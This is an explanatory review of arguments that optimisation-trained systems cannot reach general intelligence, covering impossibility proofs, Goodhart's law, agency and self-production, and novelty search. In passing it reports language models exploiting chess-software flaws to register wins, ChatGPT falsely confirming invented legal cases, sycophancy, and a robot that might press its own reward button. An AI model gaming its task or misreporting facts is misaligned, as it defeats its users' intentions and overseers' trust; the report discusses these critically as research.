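The oldest argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) summarises them as showing that every algorithm has the same average performance across all possible optimisation problems. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must do worse on others. A generally intelligent system would have to do well on unfamiliar problems, and the theorems seem to imply that no algorithm can do this better than any other.

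Suppose a box has a lamp and two switches, which together have four settings. A learner has seen three of the settings, and the lamp was off each time. Either the lamp is always off, or it comes on only at the fourth setting. If both kinds of box are equally common among those the learner might meet, predicting "off" for the fourth setting is right half the time, and so is predicting "on". A cleverer learner or a faster computer would do no better, because the first three settings carry no information about the fourth.

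The theorems apply to every algorithm, not just gradient descent. Evolution and program search have the same average performance, and so does a human brain if it works by an algorithm. If the theorems ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in people.

The assumption that all rules are equally common does not hold. If nine boxes in ten follow the simpler rule, a learner that guesses "off" is right 90% of the time. The blog post *Counting Arguments and AI* points out that the problems people want to solve are not random draws and tend to resemble each other, so a technique that works on one often works on others. Pfister and Jud add that intelligence is only useful in a world with regularities, since in a completely random one nothing learned would help with anything new. An intelligent system can therefore do better than other methods in regular worlds and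 worse in irregular ones, where intelligence is not needed.

The theorems do show that a learner needs some built-in assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. Many image-recognition networks, for example, are built to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in a picture. As Pfister and Jud note, stronger assumptions make learning more efficient where they hold, but they are also more likely to be wrong. Designers of alternatives to gradient descent face the same dilemma.

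### The Ingenia theorem

In the more recent *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human behaviour has a pattern, but try to prove that nobody could find it in a feasible amount of time. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so some program does behave like a person. They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who looks for such a program under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future.

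Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described by n bits, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, a program that picks at random is right 1% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too fast. She also doesn't have to succeed every time.

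According to the theorem, this task is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow extremely fast as n increases. For example, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about a thousand steps for n = 10 and about 10^30 for n = 100.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We get random examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. We are promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we have to say which. (For strings of 100 bits, "noticeably" could mean above about 50.1%.) Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so on the standard assumptions of computer science no fast method solves it.

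Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this several times, and keep the best program. That program would almost certainly beat chance if a perfect program exists, and could not beat chance if none does. The test would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia has no such method.

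Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. Their proof contains no gradient or loss function. If the proof were sound, it would also apply to an evolutionary method that learned from human examples, so it gives no reason to replace optimisation with another way of learning from the same data.

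### The gap between human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method needs to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people, so it could fail on those and still work on human data. The proof works only if AI-by-Learning means learning from any source of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned that way.

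Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning that is known to be possible. Every step still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet in 2012. The same substitution works for telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy to learn for pictures of any size. This second example answers the possible objection that ImageNet is one fixed task, while the theorem is about what happens as situations grow.

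A family of problems can be intractable even when many of its members are easy. For example, checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. Learning human behaviour might also be an easy case, because human behaviour has so much structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences.

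A useless program can also meet the low standard for success. Suppose there are ten possible replies and exactly one suits each situation, so that random choice scores 10%. If "thank you" suits a fifth of all situations, a program that always says "thank you" scores 20%. This program solves AI-by-Learning as defined, and Dr Ingenia could find it by counting replies. The formal task is hard only when simple tricks like this fail, and they plainly work for human behaviour.

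Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem in a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In a footnote, they allow that AI may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across domains in general. That exception would account for ImageNet, but it does not fix the proof, because no step in the proof depends on whether a task is narrow or general.

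One possible repair is to look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. For example, a patient person can scramble a message using a secret random key, and no learner without the key could predict the result. But other people couldn't predict it either, and nobody would think them less intelligent for that. Guerzhoy notes that people usually do such work on paper, and that a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier task. It is also unclear how wide a range of algorithms people can carry out in their heads.

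Children give a further reason for doubt, because they learn to behave like other people from a limited number of examples, helped by whatever evolution built into their brains. The theorem does not rule out a machine starting with equally helpful assumptions. Guerzhoy does not claim that one will, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### Other claims of impossibility

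Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program could in principle behave like a person. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a more radical thesis from its authors' earlier book, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems we would have to model to build it. One objection it considers is that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. This objection draws on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any of a wide class of functions as closely as we like.

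Those theorems are weaker support for AGI than they sound, because they guarantee that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. But the impossibility thesis doesn't follow just because our models of the brain are imperfect. Meteorologists can't model the atmosphere exactly either, yet their forecasts are useful. A machine might also match the range of human abilities without modelling a brain at all.

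Other arguments set the standard for general intelligence too high, or offer no proof. The online essay *The Infinite Choice Barrier* presents a theorem that, for any algorithm, there is some problem on which its answer is far from the best one. The theorem may be true, but people also fail at some problems, and general intelligence, as most researchers use the term, does not require perfection. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks cannot reach AGI at any scale because they are static function approximators. This is a conceptual argument, not a proof, and its strength depends on whether general intelligence requires more than a static function.

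### Must a network forget?

Ibias aims his proof more directly at optimisation. He formally defines catastrophic forgetting as any change in a network's answers to inputs it has already learned. This is much broader than the usual meaning, which is the abrupt and drastic loss of an earlier skill when a network learns a new one.

Suppose the one-weight network from the beginning of this report stops training at w = 2.92, so it outputs 5.84 for x = 2, where the correct output is 6. We then train it on a new point, x = 5 and y = 15. A gradient step of size 0.01 raises w to 2.96, which improves the output for x = 2 to 5.92. Under Ibias's definition, this improvement counts as catastrophic forgetting.

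According to his Theorem 3, any optimisation method that stores what it learns in weights must forget if it learns one set of inputs and then trains on a separate set that poses a different problem. He argues by contradiction. Learning the second set changes the weights. If the answers to the first set had stayed the same, he reasons, an earlier result, Theorem 1, would mean that the weights had not changed. So the old answers must have changed.

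But Theorem 1 is about networks that agree on both sets of inputs. Here the old and new networks agree on the first set and disagree on the second, so the theorem doesn't apply. Its proof also assumes that weights solving different problems must give different answers to every input.

A network with two weights shows that both the assumption and Theorem 3 are false. Let

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 0), which the weights (2, 0) do. The second task is to output 3 for the input (0, 1). With the same weights, the network outputs 0, so the squared error is 9. The derivative for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which gives 2 × (−3) × 0 = 0 for w₁ and 2 × (−3) × 1 = −6 for w₂. Gradient descent therefore leaves w₁ unchanged and moves w₂ towards 3. The weights end at (2, 3), so the network outputs 3 for the new input and still outputs 2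 for the old one.

Forgetting does occur when tasks share weights. Suppose the second task is instead to answer 3 when the input is (1, 1). With the weights again starting at (2, 0), the network answers 2. Both weights now affect the error equally, so gradient descent raises them by the same amount and ends at (2.5, 0.5). This changes the answer to the first task from 2 to 2.5. Real networks routinely share weights among tasks, and experiments have found severe forgetting in them.

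Even here, the weights (2, 1) would solve both tasks. Training didn't find them because it used only the new example. Gradient descent on both examples together would have found them. Ibias says that rehearsal, which mixes old examples into new training, only mitigates the problem. That may be true of large networks in practice, but it isn't true of every network.

Ibias exempts from his theorem a set of connected networks that each handle a single task. But the theorem should apply to this set too, because we can list all the networks' weights together and treat the set as one weighted system, and his definition does not limit how a system combines its weights with its inputs. The two-weight network in the first example is such a set, with one weight for each task.

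Ibias also concludes that a single huge network cannot solve several different tasks. This would not follow even if Theorem 3 were true, because the theorem is about learning one thing after another. Language models learn translation, arithmetic and programming from mixed data, as parts of one prediction problem, and Ibias states in another theorem that new inputs from the same problem cause no forgetting. Forgetting is therefore at most an obstacle to continual learning.

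The same mistake undermines his proof that every weight-based method must overfit, meaning that it does well on its training data at the expense of new cases. He argues from Theorem 1 that a network cannot solve both its training problem and a slightly different one. But the one-weight network with w = 3, trained only on x = 2 and y = 6, also gives the right answer, 15, when x = 5.

### What Goodhart's law limits

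According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this law to argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They first give three reasons why a trained model never fully meets its objective: no finite network can represent every function, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it reaches the best possible weights. The objective also only approximates what the developer wants, because nobody can write down human preferences completely.

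Small gaps like these can matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose an employer hires whoever scores highest on a test of ability marked from 0 to 10, but a fault in the marking software adds up to 1,000 points to one script in a thousand. With ten applicants, the fault will probably affect nobody, and the winner will be good. With 10,000 applicants, it will affect about ten. One of those ten will almost certainly win, and their ability will be about average. If the fault favours weak applicants, the winner will usually be worse than average.

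Maier and colleagues rely on recent theorems about which of these outcomes to expect. The outcome depends largely on whether extreme values are more common in the true goal or in the error, the difference between the measure and the goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common, further optimisation still helps. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions, and nobody can measure the error for a goal that nobody can write down. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because an AI system can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't cover. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one.

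The argument implies a limit on how well a system serves its designer's intentions, but not on how capable it becomes. In one experiment that Maier and colleagues cite, researchers told language models to beat a chess engine. Some models judged the engine too strong to beat by legal play and exploited flaws in the software to register a win, which took skill. Maier and colleagues mainly fear that systems with the wrong goals will become too capable for people to control. That fear would make little sense if optimisation could not produce capable systems.

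### What a sound proof would need

Guerzhoy sets out three requirements for an impossibility proof about human-level AI, without ruling out that someone could meet them. The proof would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough for mathematics to apply, including the structure that makes it easier to learn than arbitrary data. It would also have to cover every inductive bias that a designer might build in, since a task that is too hard for blind search may be easy with the right assumptions. Finally, the part of human behaviour that it showed to be unlearnable would have to matter, unlike messages scrambled with a secret key.

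A quick way to check such a proof is to replace general intelligence with an easy task, such as judging brightness. If the same reasoning would rule out learning that task too, something is wrong with the proof. A proof against optimisation in particular would also need a step that is true of gradient descent but false of the proposed replacement.

Such differences do exist. Suppose each example is a random string of bits, labelled by whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. Someone who knows the form of the rule can find the subset by solving linear equations, using only slightly more examples than the string has bits. Ordinary gradient training gets almost no guidance when the subset is large, because every wrong guess at it does no better than chance. A case against gradient descent as a route to AGI based on this example would have to show that general intelligence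 depends on solving problems of this kind, which people are also very bad at solving by eye.

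## Arguments from what an agent is

The proofs in the previous section are meant to show limits on what a trained system can learn. Other critics argue that an optimised system is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent, meaning something that acts on goals or standards of its own. They often combine two claims that need different evidence, one about what a system can do, such as stopping when it doesn't know the answer, and one about whether its goals are its own. A chess computer can beat everyone without caring about chess, and a machine might likewise match people at every task without having goals of its own. The second claim therefore matters for general intelligence only if some abilities depend on having such goals.

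### Boundaries that an agent never trades

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked it whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that the lawyers were mistaken about the kind of thing they were consulting. A witness has a duty not to assert what she has no grounds for believing, but a recording of her testimony has no duties, even though it contains the same sentences. Sarma argues that standards of this kind, called norms, can govern only an agent, and that a language model trained on human preferences cannot be one.

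The argument has four premises:

1. An agent must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
2. It must also have an alarm that halts whatever it is doing when it is about to cross one. The threat to the boundary must set off the alarm, not a calculation that stopping would pay better.
3. Gradient descent needs a single number to raise or lower, so training puts every value on one scale.
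4. Maximising that number determines everything a trained model does.

It follows that a trained model has neither the boundaries nor the alarm, and is an instrument however well it performs.

Sarma supports the second premise with a regress argument. A monitor that works by reasoning relies on the same faculties it is supposed to check, so it can fail when they do. A second monitor to check the first would need a third, and so on. The alarm must therefore interrupt directly, as pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove before thinking, or as a watchdog timer resets a computer whose program has hung.

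The third premise is true of the training signal. If a reward model gives 100 points for accuracy, a false answer that earns 101 extra points for pleasing the user will score higher. Sarma blames this for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. As we saw with the self-driving taxi, no finite reward can guarantee strict priority when differences in risk can be arbitrarily small.

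The first premise is more doubtful, because most people would cross their own boundaries in some circumstances. A doctor who would never otherwise betray a patient's confidence might do so to prevent a murder, and we don't usually conclude that she isn't an agent. Sarma replies that people who give way under pressure have the capacity to stop but fail to use it. Yet Sarma also treats flattery, invented citations and after-the-fact reasoning in language models as evidence that they lack this capacity. People do all three too, and if these failures don't show that people lack the capacity, they can't by themselves show that models do. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise.

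### Being trained by reward and pursuing reward

The fourth premise conflates training with what happens afterwards. During training, reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur, but the finished model's weights determine how it acts, and it needs no further reward.

Suppose engineers train a robot to water plants by pressing a button that gives it a reward after each watering. Training strengthens the steps that led to watering, such as noticing a dry pot and reaching for the can. The robot may later learn that the button produces the reward and that it could press the button itself. If it cares about reward, it will do so. But the steps that training strengthened needn't have included any thought of the button, so the robot may keep watering plants for the same reason as before.

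Some agents do pursue reward, as AIXI does by definition. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Language models may also be more likely to pursue reward than the watering robot, because they are trained on text about it before reinforcement learning begins, and later training could strengthen thoughts about it. Training and acting are also less clearly separated in some systems. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent that keeps learning throughout its life does both at once. Finding out whether a particular model pursues reward therefore requires studying that model.

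When a trained system optimises internally, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and call the quantity it maximises its mesa-objective. That quantity can differ from the one used in training. So the fourth premise fails if the model doesn't maximise anything when it runs, or if it maximises something other than the training objective.

Sarma accepts a similar point about people. Natural selection favours reproductive success, so one might object that the argument would deny agency to humans too. Sarma replies that evolution built mechanisms that follow their own logic and do not calculate fitness at every step. The same reply could be made for neural networks. A defender of the argument might answer that gradient descent sets every weight, whereas evolution leaves much to experience. But the fourth premise is about how the finished system gets from one state to the next, and training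 that sets every weight can still produce a system that maximises nothing.

### Whether a single number can train a machine to stop

A small example shows that it can. A power saw receives a requested speed, u, from 0 to 10. A sensor gives t = 1 if a finger is touching the blade and t = 0 if not. One weight, w, connects the sensor to the motor:

speed = max(0, u − w × t)

At first w is 0, so a finger on the blade doesn't change the saw's speed. We train the saw on one case, in which the requested speed u is 10, a finger is on the blade (t = 1) and the correct speed is 0. The saw runs at 10, so the squared error is 100 and its derivative with respect to w is −20. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises w to 10. After that, a finger on the blade brings the speed to exactly zero at every setting, and without a finger the saw runs at the requested speed.

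The loss was a single number, but the finished saw doesn't compare rewards or weigh the job against the finger. Contact with the finger triggers the stop. Sarma would say that w is only a heavy preference, which enough pressure can overcome. A request of 12 would indeed run the saw at speed 2 with a finger on the blade, and Sarma explains jailbreaks, the prompts that get models to break their rules, in much the same way. But whether a request can override the stop depends on the size of the weight and the range of the inputs, and a cap on requests would make the stop absolute.

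A better reply is that the saw follows a rule, and norms are more than rules. "Don't assert things without enough evidence" applies to situations nobody has foreseen, and Sarma argues that no finite list of rules can capture it. That may be right, but whether a trained detector of weak evidence would work in unfamiliar situations depends on how well networks generalise. We can't tell that just from the fact that training used a single number.

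The distinction between norms and rules also makes the alarm harder to understand. Recognising a doubtful legal citation takes knowledge and judgement, yet the alarm is supposed to work without inference. Pain and watchdog timers work without inference because they respond to something simple. It is hard to see how an alarm that simple could detect every breach of a norm.

Researchers could test the claim about ability by training a model to stop when it lacks evidence, then giving it increasingly strong incentives to continue in subjects that its training on stopping did not cover. They could also look for the internal component that detects the lack of evidence and disable it to see whether the stopping depends on it. If the model stopped regardless of the incentive, and the same component was responsible in every subject, the case for the fourth premise would be very weak. Sarma reports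 no such experiment. The claim about agency is much harder to test, because Sarma holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the alarm but never that it has one.

### Goals that come from staying alive

Another argument starts from biology. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of DNA. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. Those conditions depend on a membrane that controls what enters and leaves, and the cell makes the membrane from its own fats and proteins. Each process therefore depends on the others, and together they produce the cell. Biologists call this self-production, or autopoiesis. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it isn't self-producing because it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

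In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that goals come from having to keep oneself alive. A cell falls apart if it stops working, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying alive. A program doesn't have to do anything to continue existing, since it can sit on a disk for ten years and then run exactly as before. Its objective comes from the people who made it, even when it is as broad as continuing any piece of text. Jaeger counts setting one's own goals among seven features of general intelligence, along with abilities such as reasoning, common sense and coping with ambiguity. He concludes that no amount of data or computing power will make current systems generally intelligent.

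A goal's origin can't be the whole difference between an organism and a language model, because a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. Natural selection favoured bacteria that swam towards food. Jaeger can answer that the bacterium's existence depends on finding food, whereas a language model's existence doesn't depend on predicting the next word. But people don't need many of their goals to survive either. If someone spends her evenings restoring old clocks, that goal is still hers. Perhaps this is because she learned it as a creature with bodily needs. But it might be because she understands the goal, endorses it and could give it up, and a machine without a metabolism might conceivably do the same.

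Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production but doubts that the simulation would be an agent, because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the genes code for the enzymes that read them. A program would have to build its own hardware to do anything comparable, and he expects that AGI, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory. His objection therefore applies to all algorithms on digital computers, including a program that evolved without any objective function. Much of it would not apply to a machine that rebuilt its own body, even if gradient descent had trained the machine's controller.

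López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also start from self-production but reject a single yes-or-no test of agency. They separate four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the structures that keep it going, using matter from outside |
| Goal-directedness | Acts in ways that tend to keep it viable |
| Agency | Anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly |
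| Open-endedness | Changes its own ways of sensing and acting, and the standards by which it counts as doing well |

A data centre running a chatbot fails the first condition because technicians replace its broken chips. The chatbot may do better at anticipation, though López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation to arise from the system's own organisation. They also say that an internal purpose alone is not enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine. An advantage of their approach is that each condition could be checked. They want to replace arguments about whether something "is an agent" with measurements, including for artificial systems.

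Some researchers see no conflict between self-maintenance and optimisation. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, writes a self-maintaining agent's aim as a loss function, with one term for curiosity and another for "empowerment", or how much control the agent has over its future. He admits the definition has "rather weak formal grounds". As printed, the formula makes the agent minimise empowerment unless the weight on that term is negative, although he says the agent should seek more. Even a corrected formula would only describe how such an agent behaves, and would not settle whether its goals are its own.

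### Relevance, and uses that nobody can list

The biological critics Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman also argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so no program can contain them all. An umbrella keeps off the rain, but it can also hook a ball out from under a car, prop open a window or scare off a goose. Psychologists call such possible uses affordances, and they depend on the user's abilities as well as the object. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* quotes Kauffman and Roli as holding that the use of a thing comes before any symbols we might later put in a mathematical model.

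Jaeger combines this with a problem about relevance. A chess program operates in what he calls a small world, where the rules define every possible situation. Organisms live in a large one, where they first have to work out what the problem is. A woman who smells something odd in her kitchen could check the oven, the bin, the wiring or the dog. To treat this as a search for the best answer, she must already know which things are relevant. But finding out what is relevant looks like another search, which needs its own list of relevant things, and so on. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that because organisms can pick out what matters, agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational.

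Jaeger's own example suggests a way out of the regress. He says that even a bacterium can deal with relevance, because it has evolved mechanisms that tell nutrients from toxins. Selection gave the bacterium a useful bias, so it doesn't have to search through every feature of its surroundings, and training can give a network useful biases too. An animal's needs also help it decide what matters at a given moment, since a thirsty animal is more interested in water. A request can do this too. A plumber called to someone else's kitchen knows what to attend to without needing the water himself.

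The lack of a list of uses also doesn't imply that a program can't find new ones. Nobody can list every English sentence, but people who know English constantly produce and understand new ones. A system that can predict what happens when it pulls, wedges or waves a long hooked object could discover, without being told, that an umbrella can retrieve balls. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* takes this approach with robots, which explore their surroundings to learn what they can do with things. *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* (Linson, Clark and colleagues, 2018) applies a theory based on prediction to affordances and to the frame problem, AI's version of the problem of relevance, in artificial and natural systems.

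The argument works only if people can find uses for objects that no learned procedure could find. One could test this by giving a system a practical problem that requires a use absent from its training data. Repeated success with varied objects would be strong evidence against the claim about ability, though it would not show whether the system wanted the ball. How current models handle unfamiliar problems is therefore relevant to the claim about ability.

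### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations that go beyond anything they have observed and then trying to refute them, not by generalising from data. The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. Thomas (2025) uses these ideas in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* to argue that more data and larger models will not lead to AGI, which he defines as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanations without limit.

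Part of his case is the standard result that no method can always predict, from records alone, what will happen when we intervene. Suppose that a red lamp and a green lamp always go on and off together, and are on half the time. The red lamp may control the green one, the green lamp may control the red one, or a hidden timer may control both. All three arrangements produce the same records, however long we watch, but they differ in what happens when we switch the red lamp on by hand. If red controls green, the green lamp will come on. Under either of the other arrangements, the green lamp is unaffected and will be on only half the time.

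The result is correct, but it applies to every learner that only observes, whether or not it uses gradients. A reinforcement-learning agent acts and sees what follows, so it could press the switch. Text also contains reports of other people's experiments, so a model trained on an electrician's notes may learn which lamp controls the other without touching a switch. The result counts against passive observation without causal assumptions, which training by optimisation doesn't require.

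Thomas has a second argument that applies more directly to trained networks. When engineers fix a language model's architecture, vocabulary and maximum text length, they also fix the set of functions it can compute, which he calls its hypothesis space. Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning select functions from this set but never add to it. If correcting an error requires a function outside the set, he argues, no amount of training will correct it.

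A fixed set of functions is less limiting than it sounds, because each function can produce an enormous range of texts. A typewriter has a fixed set of keys, yet someone can use it to type a new theory. A language model likewise gives some probability to every text that fits within its maximum length, including texts that state new theories. Making a good theory more probable doesn't require a new architecture, just as a scientist doesn't, as far as we know, need a new kind of brain cell to have a new idea. Thomas could rightly reply that the difficulty is in finding the good theory among all the bad ones, but any method has that difficulty, including conjecture and criticism.

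Training can also involve something like conjecture and criticism. When a program checks a model's answers during reinforcement learning, the answers resemble conjectures and the checks serve as criticism. Popper himself compared the growth of science to natural selection. The main difference is that the program's standard stays fixed, whereas scientists sometimes decide they were asking the wrong question. For this reason, Thomas requires an AGI to be able to rewrite its own objectives. His view gives a reason to think that having one's own goals matters for ability, because a system that can't question its objective can't correct an error in it.

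A trained system would be evidence against Thomas's claim about ability if it proposed an explanation absent from its training data and that explanation survived experiments designed to refute it. The evidence would be stronger if the system also identified its original question as badly posed. No finite number of such successes could show that a system creates explanations "without limit", but we can't show that about people either, and Thomas says no test of AGI can be definitive. Some of his conclusions are also less of a discovery than they seem, because they depend on his definitions. He defines intelligence as efficiency in creating explanations and calls skill in using them competence. By these definitions, a model can solve very hard problems and still have little intelligence.

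### Designs without a working system

All three lines of argument have led to proposals for alternative foundations. Thomas outlines a research programme called Causal Mechanics, which he describes as a scaffold for future systems. In it, a system can change its hypothesis space as part of ordinary learning, and it keeps causal mechanisms separate enough to change one without disturbing the rest. However, a system that prefers explanations that are harder to vary is still ranking its options.

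Sarma specifies what an alarm must do but not how to build it, and nobody has built a system to this specification. The alarm must respond to a threatened boundary, and it must interrupt the system directly instead of adjusting the system's settings. Sarma allows that a system might combine an optimising core with a part that doesn't optimise, but says engineers would have to examine each such design. A safety filter that blocks a model's outputs does not qualify, because it manages the model from outside and the alarm must be part of the system's own architecture. But engineers can build a filter into the same network, so it is unclear what counts as outside. If Sarma is right about observation, an engineer who built the alarm could also never prove that it was the right kind.

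In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) makes the most detailed proposal, which is that researchers should stop designing intelligence and instead design a world in which it could evolve. Zare calls this change the OMEGA Shift ("Optimization and Maximization to Emergence through Generative Autopoiesis") and the proposed system RECLAIM. It would begin with a population of tiny neural networks of 5 to 50 nodes each, spread over a grid. Streams of numbers, text, wave signals and random noise would flow across the grid, and the networks would survive by predicting them.

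Each network, or unit, has a store of energy that changes at every step:

new energy = old energy + αCV − βK − γ

V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the cost of its computation and γ is the cost of merely existing. The researcher fixes α, β and γ. C measures how economically the unit predicts its next input:

C = (size of input ÷ number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

For example, a unit that uses 5 active nodes on an input of 20 numbers, with a prediction error of 0.1, has a C of about 3.6. With an error of 3, C is about 0.2. If αV is 1 and the two costs add to 1, the first unit gains 2.6 units of energy per step and the second loses 0.8. A unit disappears if it runs out of energy, and if it saves enough, typically twice its starting energy, it splits its energy with a mutated copy of itself. Units can also feed on each other's outputs, which Zare hopes will create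 food chains and an endless arms race.

RECLAIM drops gradients but keeps a good deal of optimisation. Zare concedes that the energy equation acts as a fitness function, the score that determines which candidates survive in ordinary evolutionary computing. Within a unit's lifetime, the energy gained or lost in processing also determines whether active connections get stronger or weaker, much as a reward would. Zare defends this by arguing that the equation works like gravity, which affects which structures stand but is not a measure of what anyone wants. On this view, the score does not stand for a human goal, so there is no gap between the two for a unit to exploit.

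But there is a human goal behind it, which is to produce intelligence. Zare identifies several ways units might survive without becoming intelligent, such as copying the input straight through, deleting most of their own network or memorising short patterns. The design includes a countermeasure for each one. Goodhart's law would lead us to expect loopholes like these, and Zare admits that survival might not select for complex thought. The units also wouldn't satisfy Jaeger, because Zare uses "autopoietic" only to mean that a unit must keep processing data to continue, and does not claim that it makes its own physical parts.

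RECLAIM is still a theory, and Zare leaves the full experimental plan to a later paper. The theory makes six predictions that an experiment could refute. Units should specialise in different kinds of data, avoid random noise, form food chains, evolve differently in separate runs, grow larger networks and use less energy over time for each improvement in prediction. Some of these results would be unsurprising. Units should avoid noise, for example, because any unit that feeds on it starves by design. Larger networks would be more interesting, because the equation deducts energy for every active node. None of the six results would show that the units had become generally intelligent or had goals of their own.

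## Experiments on search without a fixed goal

RECLAIM has not been built, but the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have run experiments on search without a fixed goal since the late 2000s. At first they wanted to know whether such a search could find things that a goal-directed search misses. Later they and their colleagues suspected that the way a search proceeds also affects how a neural network is organised inside, even when its output stays the same.

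### Novelty search

In goal-directed evolution, a computer makes many slightly different candidates, scores each by how close it comes to the goal, and breeds from the best. This works badly when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. You have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out, and a search that scored moves by how far out your fingers were would discard that first push. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive.

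Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores a candidate by how differently it behaves from the others:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to it among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The researcher chooses k and defines behaviour. For robots in a maze, Lehman and Stanley defined behaviour as the robot's position when its time ran out, and measured the difference between two behaviours as the squared distance between the positions.

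Say that k is 2 and that earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.25. A robot that reaches 6 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores (9 + 16) / 2 = 12.5 and breeds. Once it is in the archive, the next robot to stop at 6 metres scores only (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5, so robots have to keep reaching new places to score well.

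Lehman and Stanley combined this score with NEAT, which evolves both the weights and the wiring of a neural network. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. Simple behaviours therefore tend to appear before complicated ones, which may be why the search doesn't just produce endless pointless variations.

In the maze experiment, each network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Goal-directed search scored robots by their straight-line distance from the goal at the end of a trial, so it favoured robots that got stuck in dead ends just short of the goal. In the harder of two mazes, 39 of 40 runs of novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal, compared with 3 of 40 for goal-directed search and 4 of 40 for choosing parents at random. In the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search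 always succeeded, but goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials (56,334 on average, against 18,274) and produced networks with nearly three times as many connections.

Scoring the goal-directed robots by the remaining distance along the corridors would have helped them, because every step on the right route would have counted as progress. But the experimenters could have calculated that distance only because they could see the route, and Lehman and Stanley argue that nobody can see the route to an ambitious goal in advance.

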